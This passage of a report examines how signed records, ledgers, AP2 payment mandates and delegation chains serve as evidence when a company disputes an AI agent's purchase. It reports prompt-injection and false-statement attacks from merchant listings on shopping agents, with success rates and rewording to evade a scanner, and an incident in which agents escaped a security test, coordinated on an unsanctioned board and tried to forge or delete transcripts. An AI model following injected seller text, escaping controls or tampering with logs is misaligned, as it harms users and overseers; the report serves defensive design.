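The operator signs both roots. Birch receives an inclusion proof for its order, *t*3, computes root A and finds a valid signature on it. The auditor downloads all seven tokens, computes root B and finds a valid signature on that root too. The operator adds each new token to both versions, and every later consistency proof passes because each reader checks a new root only against roots they already hold.

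Birch and the auditor will discover the fraud if they compare roots. In an honest ledger, the seven-entry root would represent an earlier state of the eight-entry ledger, and the operator could prove it. Here it cannot, because the fourth entry is *t*3 in one version and *t*4 in the other. The two signatures prove that the operator cheated, but not which version is the original. A judge would still have Alder's signature on the order, but no trustworthy date for it. Birch needs that date if Alder says that a thief copied its key on 10 November.

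### Exchanging roots

The two readers need a channel that the operator does not control. A root is only 32 bytes long, so Birch could read one to the auditor over the telephone. *Fortress* (2026), a design for logs that resist such forks, describes the problem that arises when users can reach each other only through the server they are checking. The server can show them different data and then intercept the messages that would have revealed the difference. Signing the messages does not help if the users also get each other's public keys from that server.

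In *VCT* (2026), a system for recording conversations with AI models, a user's devices compare signed roots. The devices encrypt this exchange with a key derived partly from the user's password, and conversations pause during the comparison so that no root changes.

Exchanging roots is less useful if the ledger issues receipts before making entries, as Certificate Transparency logs do. Their receipt is a promise to add a certificate, typically within 24 hours, but a dishonest operator can leave it out. The certificate is then missing from every version of the log, so all the roots match.

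*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) uses formal methods to test whether Certificate Transparency can always identify who was responsible for a false certificate. It can if the logs are honest. Exchanging roots does not remove the need for that assumption, but auditing the receipts does. Chrome users who opt in send Google a sample of the receipts they encounter, and Google checks that the logs included the certificates as promised. These users give up some privacy, because the receipts reveal which websites they visited. A receipt under RFC 9943 already contains an inclusion proof, so Birch does not have to trust a promise that the entry will be included.

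### Witnesses

Readers may never get round to comparing roots. A witness, an independent party that countersigns the state of the ledger, does the comparison for them:

1. The operator sends the witness a new root, with a consistency proof from the last root the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof and countersigns the new root only if it passes.
3. Birch accepts a root only if enough witnesses on an agreed list have countersigned it.

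Figuera traces the idea to CoSi, a protocol from 2016, and uses a witnessed log in Sello.

An honest witness will not sign both root A and root B. If there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures, both roots can pass only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses. If all five have already signed root A, the operator needs four dishonest witnesses to replace it with root B. With a threshold of two, both roots could pass even if every witness were honest, because the operator could show root A to two witnesses and root B to two others.

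The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. If one company administers the servers of five witnesses, they count as one witness. Witnesses also check only that new entries were added without changing or removing old ones, so they will countersign a ledger full of false tokens.

### Consortium ledgers

Several organisations run a consortium ledger and vote on each block of entries. The usual designs need at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* dishonest ones, as *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) sets out. A block becomes final when 2*f* + 1 members have signed it. With seven members, *f* is 2 and a block needs five signatures. For two conflicting blocks to become final, at least three members would have to sign both, and their signatures would identify them.

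Members may also sign a block without any of them checking it, so *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026) has readers check every transaction themselves. Membership also changes over the years, so an arbitrator needs to know who the members were when the ledger accepted Alder's order. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems* deals with this by tying each decision to the voting rules in force at the time and keeping a history of those rules.

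A single company can run a ledger on consortium software. The test network in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception-Reasoning-Action Pipelines* (2025) had three peers and one service that put entries in order. If Alder ran all four, the ledger would offer its suppliers nothing more than an ordinary log would.

### Anchoring in a public blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under common rules, with no single operator. Anchoring another ledger means publishing its root in the blockchain. If that ledger's operator has anchored root A, the auditor can look up the anchor and see that root B does not match the anchored root.

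Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a recorder for AI agents that groups events into batches and anchors one root per batch. The root for batch *t* is

*R*(*t*) = Hash(*M*(*t*) ‖ *R*(*t* − 1)),

where *M*(*t*) is the root of the batch's Merkle tree, so a missing batch breaks the chain. The researchers forked a log of 10,000 events at ten different places. Hash chains and trees alone exposed none of the forks, since each branch was valid on its own terms. Anchoring exposed all ten. This was bound to happen once the verifier compared the forked branch with the anchors of the original, so the test confirms the design without showing how often readers would make that comparison.

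The auditor also has to know which account to check. Alder could use two accounts to anchor two histories and tell each reader about only one. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each operator publishes its account and the address of its anchoring program, for example in a signed notice. If one account anchors two roots for the same batch, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

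Even a public blockchain can lose part of its history. In January 2019, attackers gained most of the computing power behind Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of the Ethereum blockchain. They made payments, then replaced the recent blocks with a history in which they had never paid. The exchange Coinbase counted about $1.1 million spent twice. An anchor in the discarded blocks could also have vanished, and the operator could have republished the root only with a later date. Large blockchains are much more expensive to attack, and a reader can wait until a block is final before relying on it.

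### Who would have to cheat

The table gives the smallest group that could show two readers different histories, using the thresholds above.

| Ledger | Smallest group that must cheat | What could expose them |
|---|---|---|
| A log that Alder runs | Alder | A root or token that someone else kept |
| A third-party log with five witnesses and a threshold of four | The operator and three witnesses | The countersignatures on both roots |
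| A consortium ledger with seven members | Three members | Their signatures on both blocks |
| A public blockchain | Whoever controls most of the computing power or, on Ethereum, a third of the currency that validators have pledged | Copies of the discarded blocks |

In an industry consortium, three suppliers might all want the same order to disappear from the ledger. A smaller group of outsiders with no stake in the trade could be safer.

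If Alder runs the log, the agents might also tamper with it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The investigators also documented attempts to forge, edit or delete transcripts. An anchor outside the agents' reach would have exposed later changes to any transcript already committed to it.

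Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that parties must agree in advance whose log to trust unless they use a public blockchain. A public blockchain therefore suits an agent that orders from unfamiliar suppliers. They concede that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that have already agreed on an auditor.

### What anchoring costs

Ethereum charges for work in a unit called gas. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured an average of 91,800 gas per anchor over 100 transactions on a test network. They then projected the cost of recording 100,000 events, at one event a second, on Ethereum and on a layer 2 network, which is cheaper and settles its transactions on Ethereum in batches.

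| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An intruder can rewrite anything the recorder has not yet anchored, so the time between anchors matters as much as the price of anchoring. The dollar figures depend on assumed fees and an ether price of $2,500. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds. Preparing and signing an anchor took around 30 milliseconds, and a working system could do this in the background.

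Srivastava (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce*, proposes anchoring purchases by AI agents every 60 seconds. On a laptop, building a tree of 50,000 events took 47 milliseconds, and checking one event took about 0.012 milliseconds. Srivastava calculated, but did not measure, an anchoring cost of 23,176 gas, or about $1.50. This estimate is probably too low for a root stored in a program on the blockchain, since *Authenticating IoT Data on Ethereum after Pectra and Fusaka* (2026) measured 45,507 gas for posting one root. Even at $1.50, anchoring every minute on Ethereum would cost $2,160 a day, or about 0.2% of $1 million in daily trade. Srivastava's figure of less than 0.007% could hold only on a layer 2 network.

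Batching makes these costs manageable. In the same Ethereum measurements, storing 500 hashes separately used 22,780 gas per record, while storing a single root for all 500 used 91 gas per record. Brömme also recommends batches for routine messages and individual anchors for events such as human approvals, but did not measure the design's performance.

Checking an anchor also delays readers slightly. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) reports that the check added an average of 24.5 milliseconds to a request, which Alder would hardly notice on an order for parts.

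### When a system may say "stored"

Alder's harness might report that it has stored a token when the token is only in memory. A crash would then erase it, as in Shaw's experiments. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no background queue or cryptographic proof can remove this problem. A system must either wait for the disk write or warn that the record might not survive.

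Each signed receipt in Beshane's prototype includes a field called "durable", which is true only if the system has waited for the operating system to confirm that the record is on disk. With four requests in progress at once, waiting for this confirmation cut the prototype's throughput from 27,193 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. More parallel requests did not help, because each record had to be added to a single sequence. These figures come from one laptop-class processor, and other disks would give different ones. A purchasing agent could easily work with this delay, but a busy payment service might not be able to.

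"Durable" here means only that the record should survive a crash. The disk could still fail, or someone could restore an older copy of the whole log. Alder's harness should therefore report exactly how far a token has got:

- **Received.** The token is in memory, and a crash would erase it.
- **Saved.** The token is on one disk, and Alder could still delete it.
- **Registered.** The ledger has returned a receipt that passes Birch's check, but the operator could still equivocate.
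- **Witnessed.** Enough witnesses have countersigned a root that covers the token.
- **Anchored.** A blockchain has included that root in a block.
- **Final.** The blockchain's rules no longer allow an ordinary reversal of that block.

The last two steps can be far apart. In *A Blockchain-as-a-Service Solution for TAFES-Compliant Verification of Fair Trade Certifications* (2026), a layer 2 test network typically included a transaction in about two seconds, but a transaction can be included before it is final. Brömme dates an anchor from the moment its inclusion can be verified and, where the blockchain offers finality, the anchor is final. If Birch ships on a token that is only anchored, it accepts a small risk that the anchor will disappear.

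### A log ruined by one bit

Certificate Transparency has run public ledgers for years, and some have failed without any dishonesty. On 30 June 2021, a monitoring program written by Andrew Ayer found that the certificates in a log called Yeti 2022 did not produce the root that the log had signed. Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. He flipped each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn until one version matched the tree, which showed that a single bit had changed, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray (Ayer, 2021, *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*).

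The operator could not repair the log because it had already signed a root computed from the wrong hash, and finding a certificate to match that hash would have meant breaking the hash function. Ayer added in the original diagnosis that nobody could audit the receipt for the damaged entry any more. O'Brien (2021) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome retired the log on 21 July.

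Website visitors noticed nothing, because browsers already required receipts from more than one log. An order registered in only one ledger would not have that protection. Birch should check its receipt as soon as it arrives. If a bit had flipped in Birch's entry, the check would fail, and Birch could still register the order in another ledger.

Copies can be used to repair a log if its tree is sound. *Oak 2022* (2022) reports that in 2022 the operator of another log found 370 corrupted entries and recovered the correct data for all of them from a mirror that Google kept. Later that year, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) announced the retirement of further Yeti logs after database failures that their operator could not reverse.

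### Certificates that nobody noticed

A ledger can also work correctly without anyone reading it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certification authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's authorisation. Fina said that they were internal tests with a mistyped address. The certificates went into public logs, but the first public report that Cloudflare lists dates from 1 September 2025. Fina had revoked nine by then, and on 3 September Youfu Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report* that the other three were still valid.

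Cloudflare runs its own log and sells a service that watches logs for other companies. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), it admits that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, that it had too little filtering to cope with the volume of notices, and that it had therefore left alerts off for some of its domains. It also misfiled the first two reports from outsiders. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

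A specialist company missed false entries about its own best-known address for a year and a half, which weakens the argument that Alder should have spotted a thief's order in the ledger and objected at once. Alder's agents may register hundreds of tokens a day, so its silence is weak evidence that it accepted any one of them. Birch would have a better case if it could show that Alder's software sent an alert about this order and that somebody opened it.

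### Erasure

A permanent ledger conflicts with European data-protection law, which in many cases gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Alder's order contains little personal data, but its token might name the manager who approved it. An agent that shops for a family might record their address or an illness.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data-protection authorities, adopted its final *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. According to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), the board advises against storing readable personal data on a blockchain. It recommends keeping the data in ordinary systems and putting only cryptographic evidence of it, such as a keyed hash, on the chain. The right to erasure still applies in full. Slaughter and May's *EDPB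 finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* adds that the board does not accept the technology's difficulties as an excuse for breaking the law.

The EDPB's report on its public consultation (2026) also favors ledgers with controlled membership on one point, because they make it easier to decide who is responsible for what. A company choosing a ledger may therefore have to weigh easier compliance against the protection a public blockchain offers, since no small group can rewrite it.

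An ordinary hash would not hide a name from anyone with Alder's staff list, so Alder should add a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

digest = Hash(salt ‖ "Approved by M. Novak").

The ledger stores only the digest, and Alder keeps the salt and the text in its own files. If Novak has a right to erasure, Alder deletes both. The digest stays in the tree and every proof still passes, but nobody can test whether it refers to Novak. Birch must also delete any copy it received, or it could still link the digest to Novak.

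Agent Flight Recorder instead encrypts each event and destroys the key on request. Operators have to destroy the key for the whole batch, because anyone who has it can derive the keys for individual events again. The log also keeps a hash of the unencrypted event, so someone could still confirm a guess at the contents of a short, predictable event. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the law.

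Once the text and the salt are deleted, Alder and Birch can use the digest to prove that someone registered something on 3 November, but not that it was Novak's approval or that Novak approved 40 units rather than 400. If Alder gives each field its own salt, it can later erase the name and still prove the quantity and the price.

European law allows an organisation to keep personal data it needs for a legal claim, so Birch may be able to refuse to delete its copy while the order is in dispute. An auditor who arrives after a lawful deletion has no such copy. A company could also delete an embarrassing approval and say an employee had asked it to. To make that harder, Alder's auditor could require Alder to register a new token for every deletion. The token would give the position of the old entry, the date and the legal ground, but not the name.

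## Whether a valid signature shows what the principal wanted

Alder can accept that its key signed the order for 400 units and still say that someone misled its agent, or that the agent had no authority to spend $52,000. Both objections concern what Alder wanted, and an action token contains little evidence of that.

In the terms of *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Birch has key-holder non-repudiation but lacks intent non-repudiation. The review argues that more cryptography cannot close this gap. It suggests that having a person approve each consequential action might close it, or a formal proof that the action falls within the original instruction.

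The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to supply the missing evidence. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* promises "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user". Google designed the protocol mainly for people whose agents shop for them, but Alder could follow the same steps if its purchasing manager acted as the user and paid with a company card.

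### Two mandates for one cart

Under version 0.2, released in April 2026, a purchase needs two mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorised. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers the goods. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money, including the credential provider, which is often a digital wallet. Each mandate has an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which approves one transaction.

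| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | One finished cart |
| Payment mandate | Highest amount, permitted payees, cards and dates | One exact amount to one payee |

Without a link between the two, someone could attach Alder's payment mandate for one order to a different cart. AP2 links them through a shared hash:

1. Birch lists the goods, the prices and the total in a checkout document and signs it.
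2. Alder's agent hashes the signed document.
3. The agent puts the hash in both closed mandates. The field is called checkout_hash in one and transaction_id in the other.

A valid pair therefore satisfies

checkout_hash = Hash(signed checkout) = transaction_id.

If anyone changes 40 to 400 in the checkout, neither mandate will match it. After the purchase, Birch and the payment processor each sign a confirmation that contains the hash of the mandate they accepted. An adjudicator can compare the four documents to check that everyone dealt with the same cart. Under AP2, their contents count as evidence of what the user and the companies saw, but others decide how long to keep the documents and how to use them to resolve disputes.

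### When the manager approves the final cart

Suppose the manager is at her desk when the agent finishes a cart of 400 units. The agent cannot approve it for her and has to send the mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software, not an AI model. The screen shows 400 units of P-7 for $52,000.

The manager can refuse. If she approves with her fingerprint, Alder will find it hard to argue that it wanted 40 units. She may have approved without reading, but Birch can show that she was shown the right figures.

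Birch's argument depends on the screen being accurate. If it displayed 40 units while the manager signed for 400, that would be the same kind of mismatch that allowed the Bybit theft. The argument also depends on whose key signs the mandate. AP2 allows the mandate to be signed with the user's own credential, which an outside issuer vouches for. It also allows the company that provides the agent to collect the user's approval on its own screen and sign with its own key. In that case the manager signs nothing, and Birch has only the provider's word that she approved the order. AP2 forbids the provider from letting the agent use this key without the user's approval on that screen, but Birch cannot tell from the mandate whether the provider complied.

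### When the manager is away

Now suppose the manager wants the agent to buy the parts while she is travelling. Before she leaves, she approves open mandates with these limits:

- 40 units of part P-7
- Birch or either of two other suppliers
- No more than $5,200
- Valid until the end of the day

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so nobody can use them with a different key. The agent negotiates with Birch, receives a signed checkout, and signs the closed mandates itself. It sends the open and closed mandates together so the other companies can compare them.

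An order for 400 units would fail two checks. Birch should reject the quantity, and the credential provider should reject the amount. The second check is valuable because Birch profits from a larger order and might not look closely. But the credential provider receives only a hash of the cart, so if the manager had limited the quantity but not the amount, only Birch could have stopped the order before payment.

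Suppose instead that she had set no quantity and allowed up to $60,000 for parts. The order for 400 units would then pass every check, and Alder could no longer claim that its agent lacked authority. That is a gain over an action token. But the manager approved a range that covered thousands of orders, and the agent picked one. If a false stock figure led it to pick 400 units, the mandates would look the same as those for an order that Alder needed.

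### Merchant text that changes the choice

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this weakness in an earlier version of AP2 by asking a shopping agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for basketball shoes. When one product's description contained hidden instructions, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. It never did so without the instructions. The mandates were valid throughout, so the signatures don't prevent such attacks, though ten trials of a single request can't show how often the attacks would work in real shops.

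Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a much larger study, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, on the unmodified sample code for version 0.2. In their experiments the user is honest and the attacker is a merchant who can write anything in its own product listings. They tested three attacks on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models, which AP2's sample agents use by default.

| What the merchant's text made the agent do | Success rate | Model |
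|---|---|---|
| Look up another customer's payment method | 90% of 50 trials | Preview model that the samples specify |
| Build a cart that did not match the listing | 56% of 50 trials | The same preview model |
| Choose the more expensive of two genuine products | 73.3% of 90 trials | The preview model's successor |

The first two attacks rely on instructions, which a model can learn to ignore when they appear in a merchant's text. In the third, the merchant instead makes a false statement about stock, or about which product has replaced which, and the agent draws its own conclusion. The resulting cart lists a real product at its advertised price.

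Louck and colleagues reached these rates for the first two attacks after rewording them over three rounds. The earliest wordings succeeded only 32% and 14% of the time. The third attack worked much less often on the preview model, at 23.3%.

Larger models were not reliably safer. The third attack succeeded on all seventeen Google models in the study, and its success rate on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro was 67.1%. The rate was 41.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which usually avoided the unfamiliar product, asked the merchant about stock or suggested a third option. So a model can question a seller's statement, but Birch and the credential provider have no say in which model Alder uses.

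The model's response also depended on how the text reached it. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest false statement in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when it read the same sentence on a web page it had fetched. An agent normally reads merchants' listings by fetching them.

Birch could do something similar to Alder. If Birch's listing falsely said that P-7 now came only in cases of 400, Alder's agent might order a case, and Birch would sign an accurate checkout for 400 units at $130 each. The signed checkout would not contain the false statement. Alder would need its own copy of the listing, and the input hash in its action token would help show that the copy was genuine. A listing signed by Birch would be better evidence, since Alder controls the harness that writes the token.

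### Forty-eight threats

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines version 0.2 more broadly and lists 48 threats, ten of which produce mandates that differ from what the user meant. The rest involve misattributed signatures, untrustworthy software or directories, reused or mismatched transaction data, and gaps in the evidence for disputes.

They scored each threat with the formula

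score = 0.97 × (*C* + *A*) / 2,

where *C* is a standard severity rating for software flaws and *A* rises with features such as autonomy and tool use. Both run from 0 to 10. For planting false information before the user signs, *C* is 8.3 and *A* is 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2. A score of 7 or more counts as high. Eight threats reached that level in at least one of five ways of deploying AP2.

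The scores depend on judgement, but eight outside raters who applied the same rules agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. A high score does not mean that an attack is common, and the formula assumes no added defences. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on a test system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed.

One demonstration led a user to sign a limit that the user had not asked for:

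1. The user asked for a camera costing no more than $50.
2. An update had loosened the rule that part of the agent used to compare proposed limits with the user's request.
3. The merchant claimed that the purchase might need up to $80 of authorisation.
4. The agent drafted an open payment mandate for up to $80, with no restriction on who could receive the money.
5. The approval screen presented both terms as room for adjustment at checkout, and the user approved them.
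6. The merchant charged $80 for the camera.

The user approved the higher limit, and nobody forged anything or hid a field. But the signed limit was $30 more than the user wanted, so the signature was inaccurate evidence of intent. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the screen show the exact maximum, point out any missing restriction on payees, and refuse a maximum above the one the user stated. They also want payment protocols to tie the signed documents to relevant information from before the signature, such as the output of an agent's tools.

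### Whether signed limits bound the loss

In their documentation, AP2's designers call it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads, and tell companies to treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely instead on checks against the signed limits, which should keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded" even if an agent chooses badly.

Limits work when someone sets them well. AP2's sample agent for absent users sets a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied these two checks to the results they had recorded from attacks on 27 models, but did not attack the sample agent itself.

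| Result of the attack | Cases | What the limits did |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a different payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Inflated price | 534 | A maximum equal to the advertised price rejected all of them |
| Unrequested extra, with the total unchanged | 597 | The maximum allowed all of them |
| More expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

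But the limits are optional, and if the list is empty, a mandate can't violate it. AP2's sample agent for users who are present sets no limits. A user who sees the final cart can notice an inflated price without them, but may never learn that the agent rejected a cheaper product because of a false claim. Limits also don't help against the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists.

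The agent drafts the limits that the user approves, so an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to loosen them, as the merchant did with the camera. The limits are trustworthy only if the user reads them or ordinary software compares them with what the user asked for.

Programmers can also misread a limit. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its short example gives the maximum as 100.50. If the manager's software wrote $5,200 as 520000 and a credential provider read that number as dollars, the agent could spend up to $520,000.

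A correct limit on one order does not limit the total. An attacker who controlled Alder's agent could use the same $5,200 mandate ten times and spend $52,000. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse such a mandate unless a company has rejected the previous attempt, and leaves enforcement to the parts of the agent's software that don't use AI. Credential providers may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. A mandate meant for repeated use can include a total budget, but the budget works only if someone outside the agent keeps a running total of the spending.

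Limiting the loss is still useful. Alder would much rather argue about $5,200 than $52,000, and an insurer could price the smaller risk. But a purchase could satisfy every limit on price, quantity and supplier and still not be what Alder wanted, for example if a false statement led the agent to buy 40 parts that don't fit Alder's machines.

### What A-VIP blocks and what it can only flag

Louck and colleagues propose an addition to AP2, A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It checks each step towards payment against what the user authorised, and mostly avoids judging whether a merchant's text is honest.

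To protect payment methods, A-VIP stops the agent from naming a customer. The agent sends only its current session number, and the credential provider identifies the customer from that. The provider returns a single-use code that works only for that session, cart and merchant. A merchant's instruction to look up another customer has no effect, because the agent cannot specify whose payment details it wants.

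To protect the cart, the shopping agent records each product and price when it displays them. A-VIP accepts the signed cart only if:

- every line matches a recorded product and price
- no quantity exceeds the one in the user's request
- the currency matches
- the total equals the sum of the lines
- the payee is the merchant that displayed the product.

These checks use only comparison and arithmetic, so rewording the attack does not help the merchant. In the tests, they caught every kind of altered cart without blocking a legitimate purchase. They rely on an accurate record of what the agent displayed, which A-VIP assumes the shopping agent keeps. An intruder in Alder's harness could falsify that record.

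The third attack passes all these checks because the cart matches the listing exactly. The researchers ran the checks on 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind, and none failed. A-VIP can only flag such a purchase. If the user has set no budget and the cart contains something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product, A-VIP asks the user to confirm. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

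A-VIP also interrupts people who want the better product. In 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive item was the right choice, it asked for confirmation in all 16 that had no budget and in none of the 8 that had one. Setting a budget removes these unnecessary questions, but it also removes the warning when a merchant steers the agent to a more expensive product within that budget. Users who get many confirmation requests may start to approve them without reading.

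A-VIP also scans merchants' text for suspicious instructions. The scanner wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate cases in one demanding test, and attackers who used AI to reword their text got 79% of the cart attacks past it. Louck and colleagues therefore treat it as a secondary defence.

In Alder's case, A-VIP would reject a cart of 400 units if the manager had asked for 40. If she had only told the agent to restock P-7, there would be no quantity to compare. The price rule would not help either, since it checks for a more expensive product rather than a larger quantity of the same one.

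### Tracing an agent's key back to a person

An AP2 mandate connects one user to one agent. Larger companies may have agents that pass work to other agents, which the current version of AP2 leaves out of scope. A delegation chain covers such cases by requiring a signature each time someone passes authority on. Alder's chain might look like this:

1. A director signs a credential that lets the purchasing manager spend up to $100,000 a month on parts.
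2. The manager signs one that lets the agent's key place orders of up to $10,000 until 30 November.
3. The agent signs one that lets a sub-agent's key order P-7 for up to $6,000 that day.
4. The sub-agent signs the order.

Birch checks that each signature is valid, that each credential names the next key, and that no step grants more than the one before. The highest permitted order is therefore the smallest limit in the chain:

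min($100,000, $10,000, $6,000) = $6,000.

An order for 40 units at $5,200 passes, and an order for $52,000 fails. If Alder denies that the sub-agent worked for it, Birch can follow the signatures back to the director.

*Authorization Architectures* describes several tools for building such chains. One protocol, HDP, records a person's authorisation at the start of a session and has each agent add a signed entry. Biscuit, a format for access credentials, lets each holder add restrictions but never remove them. Verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed claims, can represent each step as a separate document.

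*Who is the 'I' in AI?* distinguishes ownership from delegation. An ownership credential names the person responsible for an agent, while a delegation credential gives the agent specific permissions for a limited time. The proposal uses these credentials to counter the threat of an owner disclaiming an agent's actions. They would stop the manager from claiming that the agent was not hers, although she could still say that she never wanted 400 units.

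The limits written into a chain may also be unclear. A maximum of $10,000 is easy to check, but the manager may have told the agent to "keep enough P-7 in stock for December". Birch cannot tell whether 400 units fits that instruction without trusting the agent's interpretation. Companies may describe permissions differently, so Birch's software might be unable to determine whether "machine parts" is narrower than "production supplies". *Authorization Architectures* lists both problems as unsolved, along with chains that cross several organisations, each of which checks only its own part.

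An agent's authority can also outlast its purpose. If on 2 November Alder stopped making the product that uses P-7, the agent's credential would still be valid the next day. An order for 40 units placed that day would have a complete chain of signatures, even though nobody at Alder wanted the parts.

The manager can make the signatures better evidence of what she wanted by writing narrower instructions. If she specifies 40 units of P-7 from one of three suppliers for no more than $5,200, ordinary software can check whether an order fits, and a signed order that passes is close to what she asked for. But to write that instruction, she has to know how many parts Alder needs and roughly what they cost, and finding that out is much of the work she wanted the agent to do.

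## Who has to prove what when a token is denied in law

Even if the manager's instructions are clear, Alder and Birch may end up before a court that cannot find out what happened but still has to decide who bears the $52,000. The court relies on the burden of proof, the rule that one party must convince the court of a disputed fact and loses if it fails. In a civil case in a common-law country, that party must show that the fact is more likely than not. If the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that Alder's harness signed the order, Birch wins this point whichever party has the burden. If the judge has no reason to prefer either account, the party with the burden loses the point.

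Under a rebuttable presumption, once a party proves one fact, the court assumes a second until the other side produces evidence against it. For example, if Birch proves that a signature from Alder's key is valid, the court assumes that the order came from Alder. Legal systems differ on how much evidence Alder needs to rebut this. In some, Alder only has to raise a real doubt, and in others it has to prove that someone else signed.

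### Paper signatures and Article 13

If someone denies a signature on paper, whoever relies on it normally has to prove it genuine. McCullagh and Caelli read Article 13 of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce as reversing this rule for digital signatures, so that the alleged signatory has to prove forgery. The Model Law is a template for national laws that the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 1996. Under section 15 of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, however, an order binds Alder only if Alder sent or authorised it, and McCullagh and Caelli concluded that Birch would have to prove this, as it would with paper.

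Article 13 is narrower than their reading suggests. Birch may treat an order as Alder's if Birch properly applied a checking procedure that Alder had already agreed to. UNCITRAL (1999) explains in its guide to the law that this rule does not apply in an open environment, where no such agreement exists. An agreement made through a third party, such as a trading platform, is enough. But a supplier that Alder's agent had just found, with no platform between them, could not use the rule.

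Where the rule does apply, it can be harsher than a shift in the burden of proof, because proving a forgery may not help Alder. In its guide to a later model law, UNCITRAL (2025) notes that a recipient such as Birch may rely on a message even if it is proven that an unauthorised person sent it. Alder can protect itself by notifying Birch that the order is not Alder's. Once Birch has received the notice and had reasonable time to react, it can no longer rely on the order. Notice does not release Alder from an order that Birch can prove Alder sent.

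Birch may also rely on an order sent by someone whose relationship with Alder gave them access to its signing method, such as an employee who copied the key. This second rule applies without an earlier agreement, but it does not protect Birch if Birch knew, or should have known, that the order was not Alder's. The rule for agreed procedures has no such exception, and the drafters saw that a supplier might therefore rely on an order it knew to be false. They accepted that risk to keep agreed procedures dependable.

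A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and countries may change it or leave parts out. More than a hundred jurisdictions have enacted UNCITRAL texts on electronic commerce, according to the UN Information Service (2024). But UNCITRAL (2026) describes their uptake as uneven, and its secretariat is now working to combine six of the texts into one. Alder and Birch therefore have to check which version, if any, their country adopted.

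### Whether the key-holder should carry the burden

The best argument for shifting the burden is that Alder has nearly all the evidence, including the signing logs and the access policy, while Birch sees only a signature. McCullagh and Caelli opposed the shift but acknowledged that the law already makes some exceptions of this kind. For example, taxpayers often have to disprove the tax authority's case because they know their own affairs better. Alder is also the party that can prevent a theft, and it would have more reason to buy a hardware module if it had to prove every theft it claimed.

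The argument against placing the burden of proof on the key-holder is that an honest one may have no evidence, since malicious software can sign an order and then delete itself. McCullagh and Caelli thought neither rule would work without the trusted signing system they proposed.

Under Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995, if a signature came from an approved system, the court presumed that the person named in the certificate intended to be bound. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation*, a column in a Canadian legal magazine, recalls the headline critics imagined: "grandma chooses weak password, loses house". Utah later repealed the act in favour of a more flexible one. For secure electronic signatures, Canada presumes only that the person who appears to have signed did sign.

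Who should bear the burden of proof depends largely on who holds the key. A home user with an infected laptop cannot produce signing logs, but a company that gives an agent a purchasing budget can arrange to keep them. Between two companies, it seems reasonable to shift the burden to the buyer once the supplier has shown that it checked the signature and the certificate. The case for shifting it to a consumer is much weaker when the agent's provider holds the key, because the consumer neither controls the key nor has access to the logs.

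### What European courts presume

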